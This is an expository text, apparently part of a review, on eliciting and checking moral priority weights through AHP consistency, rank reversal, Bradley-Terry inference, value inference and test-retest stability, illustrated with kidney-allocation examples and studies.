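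Whether verbal answers count as consistent also depends on the numbers assigned to them. *Contribution of the ratio scale of expert judgments in the analytic hierarchy process* (Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana, 2025) compares seven scales for turning the same phrases into ratios. Suppose a respondent says that life-years are moderately more important than waiting, waiting is moderately more important than dependents, and life-years are extremely more important than dependents. These answers are perfectly consistent on three of the seven scales.

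| Scale | "Moderately" | "Extremely" | Weights for life-years, waiting, dependents | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1.73 | 3 | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | B |
| Saaty's | 3 | 9 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | A |
| Power | 9 | 81 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | A |

Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana are less worried about the scale, because the best and worst scales in their simulations differed by less than 8 per cent in expected performance when the expert used only verbal judgements. But scales with similar average performance can still lead to different decisions in close cases like this one. It is safer to ask for the ratio itself, or at least to show respondents what number their phrase stands for.

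Grouping the attributes can make it impossible to check for inconsistency. With life-years and waiting under "the patient" and dependents under "the family", the respondent gives only two answers, one comparing the headings and one comparing life-years with waiting, and these cannot contradict each other. Huang and Brunelli add that such headings are abstract and hard to compare, and that small changes in the answers have large effects. Changing the answer about the headings from 1 to 2 in favour of "the patient" raises that group's total weight from a half to two-thirds.

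Averaging across participants can also hide conflicts. In the 2022 kidney exercise, the overall preferences in the 28 comparisons fit a single order. Medical urgency ranked first, a short distance from the donor hospital ranked last, and children and previous living donors tied. This is little evidence that individual participants were consistent. If one person's answers form a cycle and another's form the same cycle in reverse, their answers average to 1 on every comparison.

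### Disputes over the calculation

The best-known criticism of AHP is rank reversal, which Valerie Belton and Tony Gear described in 1983. In the full method, the respondent compares the options as well as the attributes, and the options' scores on each attribute must add up to 1. Adding an option therefore changes the other options' scores and can reverse their ranking.

Suppose the comparisons between patients are proportional to the amounts. A would gain twice as many years of life as B, so A scores 2/3 on life-years and B scores 1/3. B has waited seven times as long, so A scores 1/8 on waiting and B scores 7/8. They have the same number of dependents, so each scores 1/2. With the usual weights of 0.5 for life-years, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for dependents, B wins by 0.529 to 0.471. Now patient E, who is identical to B, joins the list. A's scores become 1/2, 1/15 and 1/3, and B's become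 1/4, 7/15 and 1/3. The totals are now 0.337 for A and 0.332 for B, so the kidney goes to A.

The analyst can avoid this problem by scoring each option against a fixed standard. R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, presents this absolute measurement alongside relative measurement. The OPTN used AHP only for the weights and scored patients on fixed scales, so it avoided the problem. Some defenders of the method instead argue that a duplicate can matter, since an option may be valuable partly because it is rare. This may be true of paintings, but B's claim to a kidney is no weaker because another patient has an equally good claim.

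Rank reversal comes from the way AHP scores options, but Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008), in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, object to the eigenvector itself. They argue that if a person states a stronger preference in one comparison than in another, the calculated ratios should keep that order whenever possible. In one of their examples, which has five options, a person preferred option 4 to option 5 very strongly (7) and option 1 to option 4 strongly (5). The calculated ratios were 3.74 and 4.22, which reversed the order. Other weights would have preserved it, and the consistency ratio of 0.05 was low enough to pass the usual check.

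Korhonen replies that the person's comparisons with the other three options are also evidence. They imply that the fourth option beats the fifth by a factor of 1.80, 2.25 or 4.00. Together with the direct answer of 7, these have a geometric mean of 3.26, so the calculated 3.74 is reasonable. Pooling the answers makes sense if they are noisy estimates of something fixed. One of Saaty's examples supports this. Weights calculated from pairwise judgements of seven countries' national income were very close to the real figures, even though Bana e Costa and Vansnick found five violations of the stated order.

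No published figures exist for the weight of a year of life, and a respondent who says 7 may mean it. In the kidney example, pooling turned a direct answer of 3, which favours A, into a ratio of 1.82, which favours B. An analyst who pools moral judgements should at least tell the respondent when the pooled result overrides a direct answer.

Bana e Costa and Vansnick also give an example in which no weights could preserve the stated order. The person's answers about four of the options required

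w₁/w₃ > w₂/w₄ and w₃/w₄ > w₁/w₂

Multiplying the two inequalities together gives w₁/w₄ > w₁/w₄, which is impossible. Yet the consistency ratio was only 0.03, lower than in the examples where suitable weights existed. This objection is stronger than the first, because the ratio can be low despite such contradictions even if Korhonen's defence of pooling is correct.

### Ethical risk scores for AI

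Designers of AI systems have started to use pairwise comparisons for ethical priorities. *ff4ERA* (2025) presents a framework for scoring ethical risks and gives the example of a home-care robot whose patient refuses medication. Insisting may violate the patient's autonomy, while giving up may harm the patient's health. Experts weight the types of risk using a fuzzy version of AHP, which treats a judgement as a range of ratios instead of a single number. The framework then combines each weight with the estimated level of the risk and a measure of certainty.

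A sensitivity analysis found that the weights and the certainty measures had the dominant influence on the scores. The framework's validation covers five conditions, including whether scores move in the right direction when the inputs change. These conditions test how the model handles its inputs, so weights derived from a cycle could satisfy all of them. Fuzzy answers don't solve this problem and may make a cycle harder to see. If each 2 in the kidney cycle stands for anything from 1 to 3, all three answers are compatible with indifference. Designers should therefore publish each expert's consistency ratio and any cycles along with the weights.

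### Whether to ask people to revise

Saaty recommended repeating the comparisons when the ratio is too high. But respondents can usually make their answers consistent in several ways. The respondent who answered 3, 3 and 2, for example, could change any one of the three.

| Answer to change | New answer | Weights for life-years, waiting, dependents | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years over dependents | 9 instead of 2 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 | A |
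| Life-years over waiting | 2/3 instead of 3 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | B |
| Waiting over dependents | 2/3 instead of 3 | 0.55, 0.18, 0.27 | A |

All three repairs reduce the ratio to zero, and only the respondent can say which is right. Even people who change the same answer may change it by different amounts. If the respondent raises the 2 to 4, the ratio falls to 0.06 and B gets the kidney. If they raise it to 6, the ratio falls to 0.02 and A gets the kidney. When software simply asks people to try again until they pass, the outcome may therefore depend on where they happen to stop.

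Automatic repair is worse, because it can remove an inconsistency without anyone learning anything from it. A program could replace the answers of 3, 3 and 2 with 1.82, 1.82 and 3.30, which are the ratios between the weights it has already calculated. The consistency ratio would then be zero, but the weights would be exactly the same. A program could also repair the cycle by changing every answer to 1, which would erase the conflict. In *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models*, Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025) review correction algorithms, one of which achieves consistency ratios below 0.0001. They warn that the corrected answers may no longer match what the person meant.

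There is little evidence that lower consistency ratios mean better weights. Maceika and colleagues report that simulations by Sato and Tan found no significant correlation between the consistency ratio and two measures of the quality of the results. Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana give conflicting accounts of their simulations. In the abstract, they write that requiring consistency improves expected performance on every scale, but in the introduction they describe its contribution as "scarce" and sometimes negative.

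Revision is still worthwhile when it makes people think about the conflict. Maceika and colleagues propose using language models to explain inconsistencies in ordinary words, which could give people filling in a questionnaire alone some of the help an interviewer would give. But if the model suggests a number that would make the answers consistent, people could easily accept it without understanding the conflict. It would be better for the model to show the three answers side by side, ask which one the person would change and why, and accept "none of them" as a reply.

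Participants in the lung exercise spent an average of eight minutes on 16 comparisons, or about half a minute on each, which leaves little time to reconsider an answer. The OPTN planned for its kidney and pancreas committees to repeat their exercise after seeing the community's results. Repeating it might help members notice a misunderstanding, but it could also draw their answers towards the average. To tell which happened, an analyst needs to keep the original answers and record the reason for each change.

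If the respondent can't choose between the repairs, the analyst should keep all three sets of weights. López-García, Criado and Such (2026) go further in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, dropping fixed weights and examining how each option scores across a range of possible weights. For this respondent, two of the three repairs favour A and one favours B. That majority is no reason to give A the kidney, because it doesn't show which repair the respondent would accept.

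## Inferring weights from choices between cases

People may find it easy to say which of two patients should get a kidney even if they can't say how much more life-years should count than waiting time. If an analyst infers the weights from such choices, respondents don't have to name a number, so habits such as rounding to the nearest ten can't affect their answers. But the inferred weights depend on a statistical model of how people choose.

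### The logistic and Bradley-Terry models

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the model predicts probabilities. In the logistic form, the log odds of choosing B over A equal the weighted difference in their attributes, multiplied by a sensitivity k:

ln(P(B) / P(A)) = k × Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(B) − vᵢ(A))

With the usual weights for life-years, waiting and dependents (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), patient B scores 0.1 more than patient A. If k is 10, the log odds of choosing B are 1, so the person chooses B about 73 per cent of the time. This falls to 55 per cent if k is 2 and rises to over 99 per cent if k is 50.

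The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive score p and predicts

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The two models agree if the logarithm of p is k times the weighted sum. B's p is then 2.72 times A's, and 2.72/3.72 is again 73 per cent. An analyst can also estimate a separate p for each patient without using attributes.

Software fits the model by finding the coefficients, k × wᵢ, that make the recorded choices most probable. If these are 5, 3 and 2, dividing each by their total gives back the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) notes that the likelihood of a linear model like this is globally concave, so the search can't get stuck on coefficients that fit less well than the best ones. However, if some set of weights explains every choice, a larger k always improves the fit, so there are no finite best coefficients. Choices this consistent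 only set limits on the weights.

Inferred weights depend on the range of outcomes, as stated ones do, but the analyst can convert them from one range to another with arithmetic. For example, a coefficient of 5 over a range of 25 years of life is 0.2 per year, so it becomes 2 over a 10-year range, as when every patient would gain between 10 and 20 years. Respondents don't have to make this adjustment themselves, which almost all of Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's students got wrong.

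### Which pairs to show, and how many

The most useful pairs make people trade one attribute against another. Someone who prefers B to A must give life-years less than 2.5 times the weight of waiting. Patient D is like A except that D would gain 10 years and has waited four. Someone who prefers A to D must give life-years more than 1.25 times the weight of waiting. If a person has both preferences and answers without error, the ratio is between 1.25 and 2.5.

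Adaptive methods choose each new pair based on earlier answers, to narrow the remaining possibilities as quickly as possible. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used such a method in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* and needed roughly 40 questions per participant. They also prove that, if preferences are assumed to follow a weighted sum, the minimum number of questions grows in proportion to the number of attributes and with the logarithm of the precision required. Without that assumption, the number can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. This is a good practical reason to assume a weighted sum, but it isn't evidence that people think that way.

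Adaptive questioning is risky when early answers poorly predict later ones. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who weighed 3 to 15 attributes and judged up to 50 pairs. One adaptive method beat random pairs even when the answers were noisy. But when the simulated people weighed ten attributes and changed their weights after 20 or 30 questions, the adaptive methods often did no better than random pairs, and sometimes did worse. Random pairs are therefore safer for moral questions unless a pilot has shown that people's answers are steady.

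Zilberstein and colleagues also object to asking people to compare patients, because this has them judge the means of allocation instead of its ends. Their participants instead compared the overall results of hypothetical heart transplant policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and outcomes after transplant. Under the weights inferred from these choices, current American policy achieves 66 per cent of the best possible value and the team's own optimised policy achieves 95 per cent. These figures measure how well each policy fits the weights, so they can't show that the weights are right. The objection still has merit because some priorities, such as proportional treatment of different groups, depend on many decisions at once, as Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*.

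### One person's weights or a group's

Many surveys collect too few answers per person to fit a separate model to each one. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million comparisons from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare, but had only about 14 from each of the 1.3 million voters.

The simplest solution is to pool everyone's answers, but this can make disagreement look like indecision. Suppose half the respondents have weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other half 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, all with a sensitivity of 10. The first half choose B over A 14 per cent of the time and the second half 98 per cent. Together they choose B 56 per cent of the time, which makes them look almost undecided even though most have a clear preference.

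Hierarchical models estimate each person's weights but pull them towards the group's, most strongly for people who gave few answers. This makes people with unusual values look more typical than they are. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) uses this approach to infer individual weights from sparse Moral Machine answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a separate set of weights for each cluster of similar people, but tests this only on synthetic societies.

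### The kidney exchange study

A kidney exchange lets patients who can't use their willing donor's kidney swap donors with each other, and software works out who should swap with whom. Several sets of swaps may produce the same number of transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used ordinary people's moral judgements to choose between them.

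They first asked 100 people on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age appeared 80 times on the first list and 10 times on the second. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, appeared 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. Dependents, in fourth place, appeared just 18 and 5 times, so the researchers kept the top three attributes. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

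Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Every participant judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 answers twice, once with a separate score for each patient and once with scores built from the three attributes.

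| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Separate score | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The paper appears to list the attribute-based scores next to the wrong patients. When the scores are matched as above, they are consistent with the multiplicative model, since the score for cancer (0.291) times the score for frequent drinking (0.132) equals the score for both (0.038). The logarithms of the scores give coefficients of about 2.4 for age, 2.0 for drinking and 1.2 for cancer, or weights of roughly 0.43, 0.36 and 0.22.

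Only nine of the 28 pairs set one attribute against another. In the other 19, one patient is at least as well placed on all three attributes, so the weights depend partly on how often people chose the worse-placed patient. For example, the separate scores imply that about 19 per cent would choose a patient who has had cancer over an otherwise identical healthy one. Some of these participants may have misread the question and others may have thought that someone who has had cancer deserves more help, but the pooled model treats both kinds of answer as noise.

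The new algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the separate scores to choose among the plans that achieve it. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to breaking ties because no participant had compared saving two patients with saving three. In 20 simulations of five years each, the algorithm matched about 61.7 per cent of patient-donor pairs, the same as without the scores. With the scores, however, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The change mainly affected hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

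The exact scores had little effect on the matches, which were almost the same when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. This is reassuring for breaking ties, but not for a composite score like the one for lungs, where the size of each weight can decide who comes first.

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. Real patients are not all aged either 30 or 70, and crowdworkers may not represent the public. They also think that the people who set the priorities should be able to consult experts, for example about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and that patients, donors and surgeons should take part. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reuses the 28 comparisons to compare language models with people.

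### Adding people's reasons

A choice doesn't reveal the reason for it, so value inference uses both people's choices and their explanations to estimate how they rank named values, such as cooperation or cost-effectiveness. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's ranking and combining the rankings.

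In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) used a survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân to develop methods for the estimation step. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices in writing. Annotators labelled the values in these explanations, and a value counted as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations for that policy mentioned it.

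The method that uses only choices scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the policies for which that value is relevant. In one example, cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. But cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it scored 100 for everyone, whatever they chose.

People's explanations of their choices can correct this. Suppose the person gave 30 points to letting the market decide and mentioned only leadership as a reason. One of the methods then treats the higher-ranked values as irrelevant to that choice, so cost-effectiveness falls to 70 and cooperation to 50, below leadership. The justification is the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. A person's values should therefore appear in their explanations, unless they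 chose by intuition and found the reasons afterwards.

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues report that a method combining choices and explanations matched human evaluators 2.64 times as well as choices alone. But the two evaluators had read the same explanations, and they agreed on only 45 per cent of the 269 comparisons they both made. The 2.64 figure covers only the cases where they agreed, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

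Explanations helped less in the heart transplant study. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, but no model predicted choices better than the weighted sum. Explanations may therefore add little when the choices are informative. A ranking of values also doesn't show how much of one value to give up for another, so it can't determine whether A or B should get the kidney.

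### How inferred weights go wrong

The weights of attributes that vary together are hard to estimate separately. If the patients who would gain the most years always have the most dependents too, an analyst can estimate the combined weight of the two attributes from the choices, but not the weight of each. A survey designer can avoid this by mixing the levels of the attributes across cases, as Freedman and colleagues did, but an analyst of past hospital decisions can't change which combinations occurred.

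The size of a weight is also easy to confuse with noise, because the model estimates only the product of k and the weight. If one person has coefficients of 5, 3 and 2, and another has 1, 0.6 and 0.4, both have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They give life-years the same weight, but the second person chooses less consistently. *Importance sampling squared for Bayesian inference in latent variable models* (2013) describes a model that allows for this by giving each person a scale factor that multiplies all their coefficients.

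Averaging raw coefficients therefore gives consistent people more influence. For example, one person might have weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and a sensitivity of 20, and another might have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and a sensitivity of 2. B gets the kidney under their average weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), but A gets it under their average coefficients (7.3, 1.5 and 2.2). Dividing each person's coefficients by their sum before averaging solves this problem, but only if the noise affects all attributes equally. Someone who often overlooks the line about dependents will still appear to care less about them than they do.

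Omitting an attribute can distort the weights inferred for the others. A respondent who wants to favour the young, but sees only life-years gained, may treat life-years as a sign of age. Freedman and colleagues deliberately kept race out of their descriptions so that the algorithm couldn't learn to use it, but they warn that subtler bias could remain.

Accurate predictions don't prove that a model is right. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) reports that cutting a model of the Moral Machine data from 1,562 features to 181 left its accuracy at about 76 per cent. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) found that models built from simple rules predicted choices between kidney patients at least as well as earlier models. Under one such rule, a person considers only whether a patient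 has any dependents. A weighted sum fitted to that person's choices would wrongly give a patient with three dependents an advantage over a patient with one.

An inferred weight is therefore an estimate, and can't serve as the final standard for judging a stated one. Even if the model is right and someone's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a sensitivity of 10 they will give the kidney to A about 27 per cent of the time, so a single choice of A is little reason to reject those weights. Three independent choices of A in a row would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, so observing them would be a good reason to doubt the weights, the sensitivity or the model.

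## Asking the same questions again at a later time

Someone whose weights never change can still answer the same question differently a week later. Take the person with the usual weights for life-years, waiting and dependents and a sensitivity of 10, who gives the kidney to patient B about 73 per cent of the time. The chance that two separate answers disagree is

2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.39

This person will therefore contradict an earlier answer in about two out of five retests. Before concluding that a different answer reflects a change in values, a researcher needs to know how often answers would change because of noise alone.

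### Two measures of stability

Response stability is the percentage of times a person gives their more frequent answer when shown the same case repeatedly. Someone who picks B eight times out of ten and A twice has a response stability of 80 per cent, and the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. The chance that any two of this person's answers match is lower, at 64 per cent, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs contain one A and one B.

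The table applies both measures to the choice between A and B, for people with the same fixed weights but different sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Chance of choosing B | Chance that two answers disagree | Average response stability over ten presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 39% | 74% |
| 20 | 88% | 21% | 88% |
| 50 | 99% | 1% | 99% |

Response stability also looks higher in studies that present each question fewer times. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average 75 per cent over two presentations, 66 per cent over six and 62 per cent over ten.

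Model stability draws on all of a person's answers, including those to cases that appear only once. The analyst fits a separate model to each session, uses the models to predict choices for a large set of pairs, and counts how often the predictions agree. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, correct this figure for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

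Model stability is 1 when two models make identical predictions. If they agree on 80 per cent of pairs, and each predicts the first patient will be chosen half the time, chance agreement is 50 per cent and model stability is 0.6.

### How often people change their answers

Boerstler and colleagues had people choose between fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The team switched the patients' positions and reordered the attributes to make repeats harder to recognise. The results cover the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

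People hardly ever changed their answers when one patient was the obvious choice, with response stability of at least 99 per cent in all six such cases. In the second study's three controversial cases, stability was between 86 and 88 per cent. One of these compared a patient who would gain 25 years and had waited five with a patient who would gain 20 years and had waited seven. The two also differed in dependents, weight and working hours. According to the paper's abstract, answers to controversial cases changed about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, but the figures for individual cases range from 10 to 14 per cent. Some people split their answers evenly, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

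Accidental clicks explain little of this. When people in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, they went back to change it in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

The 2025 study was much larger and used eight attributes. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Depending on the case, people changed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven attributes favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but didn't complete enough sessions. Those who did may have been more conscientious, in which case the true rate of change is higher.

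Other moral judgements seem to be about as changeable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, such as diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. People rated each action on a seven-point scale twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 14 per cent of ratings moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, and about 11 per cent moved onto the midpoint or off it. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most of them were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

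That 14 per cent counts disagreements between two answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14 per cent for controversial kidney cases. The response stability of 86 per cent in those cases can mean that up to a quarter of pairs of answers disagree. The dilemmas reach a similar level only if moves onto and off the midpoint also count. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgements of dilemmas, so the strangeness of the dilemmas probably doesn't explain the instability.

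### Close cases and complicated rules

People change their minds most about close cases. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and used them to score both patients in each repeated pair. In the controversial cases, responses were more stable when the gap between the two scores was larger (rank correlation 0.54). Haste does not appear to be the cause, since people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In one case, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give these answers and 9.1 seconds to give their usual ones.

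Close cases are the most informative for estimating weights, but a single answer to one of them is poor evidence if the person might give the opposite answer tomorrow.

Keswani and colleagues also found less stability in difficult cases, though some of this result follows from how they measured difficulty. They used each person's raw coefficients, which are small for people who answer inconsistently, so every case looks difficult for those people. Boerstler's team avoided the problem by rescaling each person's coefficients to the same overall size.

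People who spread their attention over more attributes also gave less stable answers. Someone who looks only at waiting time will give B the kidney every time, while someone who weighs eight attributes can reach a different answer in many more ways. High stability may therefore show only that a person uses a simple rule, possibly one they would reject on reflection.

The researchers divided participants at the median on each measure of stability, which gave four groups. "Unstable" here means only that a person was in the less stable half.

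| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few attributes and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with a wider spread of attributes, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many attributes in every session, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most attributes, and their importance shifted between sessions |

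### Do the weights themselves change?

The averages in the repeated kidney cases could occur without any change in weights. A person with fixed weights and a sensitivity of 20 would have a response stability of 88 per cent on A and B, about the same as the real participants had in controversial cases.

Boerstler and colleagues tested for change by comparing models from different sessions. In the second study, models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 89 per cent for a simulated decision-maker who always followed one rule. The team took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated decision-maker also never made an error, and noisy answers would reduce the agreement between models even if a person's weights stayed fixed, so noise could account for the whole gap. A fairer comparison would simulate each participant with their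 own estimated weights and sensitivity.

The same study found that models of different people agreed on 73 per cent of pairs, which makes people look almost as different from themselves as from each other. This comparison is also uneven, because the researchers fitted each person's overall model to at least 300 answers from all of that person's sessions, but fitted each session's model to about 60. Models based on fewer answers are less precise and so disagree more, which means the real difference between self-agreement and agreement with others is probably larger.

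The effect of time is better evidence that the changes are not just noise. If they were, models from sessions ten days apart should agree as well as models from sessions two days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training when the model came from the first, third or fourth session. The trend for the second session fell just short of statistical significance.

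Instability also makes people harder to predict. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. An AI system built this way would serve people with simple, settled rules better than people who try to weigh everything. But the higher error rate doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because noisy answers are hard to predict even with the right weights.

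### A change of mind or fatigue?

Suppose a person weighs all three attributes in the first session, but by the fifth gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. They may have grown tired and stopped reading the other two attributes. Or, after judging hundreds of pairs, they may have concluded that waiting time is the only fair basis for choosing. Both explanations predict the same choices, so fitting a model to the choices alone cannot distinguish between them.

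Keswani and colleagues raise this problem about the participants who narrowed their attention over time. They argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as those from reflection, and disregard arbitrary ones, such as those from fatigue. In the example, the system would use the first session's weights if the person was tired in the last session, and the last session's weights if the person had reached a considered view by then.

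If all of a person's coefficients shrink in proportion when the questions are asked again, the person has only become less consistent. If the coefficients go from 5, 3 and 2 to 0, 8 and 0, the weights have changed, though the coefficients don't show why.

If people change a judgement for a reason, the new judgement should last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking the same people to judge the dilemmas a third time. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for people who had already reversed between the first and second. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them with others accounted for only about 19 per cent of the reversals. Reflection was therefore probably not the main cause, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people often have poor insight into their own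 judgements.

Changed answers may also reflect indifference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who sees no reason to prefer either of two patients may pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing how they decide. They add that the patients will care about the result, so a system should be able to recognise such cases.

### Retesting stated weights

Most of these studies asked people to repeat choices, and there is less evidence on whether the numbers people state stay stable. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test, reported in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*. They asked 220 people in Germany for swing weights on nine aspects of health and wellbeing, including pain, mobility and loneliness, and repeated the survey about two weeks later.

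Only 42 per cent of respondents put the same aspect first both times. That is well above the 11 per cent expected from random picks, but it is a serious problem for swing weighting, where every other score depends on the top-ranked attribute. Agreement between the two sets of weights was poor for five of the nine aspects and moderate for the other four. The 147 patients with diabetes or rheumatic disease were less consistent than the general public, with poor agreement on eight aspects, so experience of illness did not make the weights steadier. The values calculated from group averages were similar in both rounds, which may be good enough for a national policy but doesn't help a system meant to follow one person's values.

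Nine aspects, several of them closely related, are harder to rank than three attributes of a kidney patient, and this survey had no interviewer. Swing weighting may still be steadier than the alternatives. *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods* (Lienert, Duygan and Zheng, 2016) compared swing weighting with a variant that combines it with SMART, the simpler rating method, among stakeholders in a Swiss decision about wastewater infrastructure. Weights changed over time under both methods, but less under swing weighting, which people found slightly harder.

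The changes in weights had a limited effect on the ranking of the six options. One unconventional, decentralised system came first or second in 92 per cent of the surveys and interviews. This is reassuring for a planner who wants a shortlist, but would be less so for a transplant service, where only the top-ranked patient gets the kidney.

An analyst should therefore check whether a change in weights is large enough to alter the decision. When life-years get 100 swing points, B gets the kidney as long as waiting gets more than 40. If a respondent gives waiting 60 points in the first interview and 45 in the second, the kidney still goes to B. If the second answer is 35, it goes to A.

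### After months or years

A policy may use the same weights for years, so two weeks is a short test of their stability. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked Swiss residents to choose one of two plans for removing chemical pollutants from water, or no change. They received the same six questions after six months and again after two years. Among the 131 people who answered all three surveys, 63 per cent of choices were the same after six months and 59 per cent after two years. Two other environmental surveys found 57 and 59 per cent after about a year.

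When the researchers repeated one question within the original survey, only 80 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. About half of the change seen after two years was therefore already present within a single sitting.

The estimated preferences were steadier than the individual choices. They did not change significantly over two years, although the sample was so small that the tests could easily have missed a moderate change. But the amount people were willing to pay, calculated from the same choices, fell significantly, from about 103 to 87 Swiss francs a year.

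Strong priorities may last longer than exact weights. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* reports a survey that patients took twice, three months apart. Their inferred weights from the two rounds agreed only weakly, with a chance-corrected score of 0.28. But among patients who had given pain relief at least half of the total importance, 88 per cent still ranked it first or second.

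Over longer periods, both respondents and the world around them may change. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026) covers three waves of a survey about COVID-19 vaccines in nine countries. Preferences were largely consistent overall, but the importance of individual attributes shifted in ways that differed between countries. The longer the interval between surveys, the harder it is to tell whether weights changed because they were unreliable or because respondents reasonably responded to new information.

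### Designing a retest

A good retest repeats cases at more than one interval. Repeating some within a session shows how much noise to expect, and repeating them one or two weeks later shows whether anything else has changed. If two answers disagree 25 per cent of the time within a session and 28 per cent across two weeks, nearly all of the change is noise. A rise to 40 per cent would need another explanation. The retest needs at least three sessions, because two can't show whether a change lasts. If the weights will guide a policy for years, the analyst should ask again after six months or a year.

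Repeating a single case is not enough to estimate reliably how likely a person is to choose each option. If a person's true chance of choosing B is 73 per cent, an estimate from six presentations has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and 20 presentations reduce it only to 10. It is better to repeat six to ten cases twice per session and analyse them together. Most should be close calls for that person, with one or two easy cases for comparison. A separate attention check can include an option that nobody should choose, such as giving the kidney to a patient who is certain to reject it and would gain no years of life.

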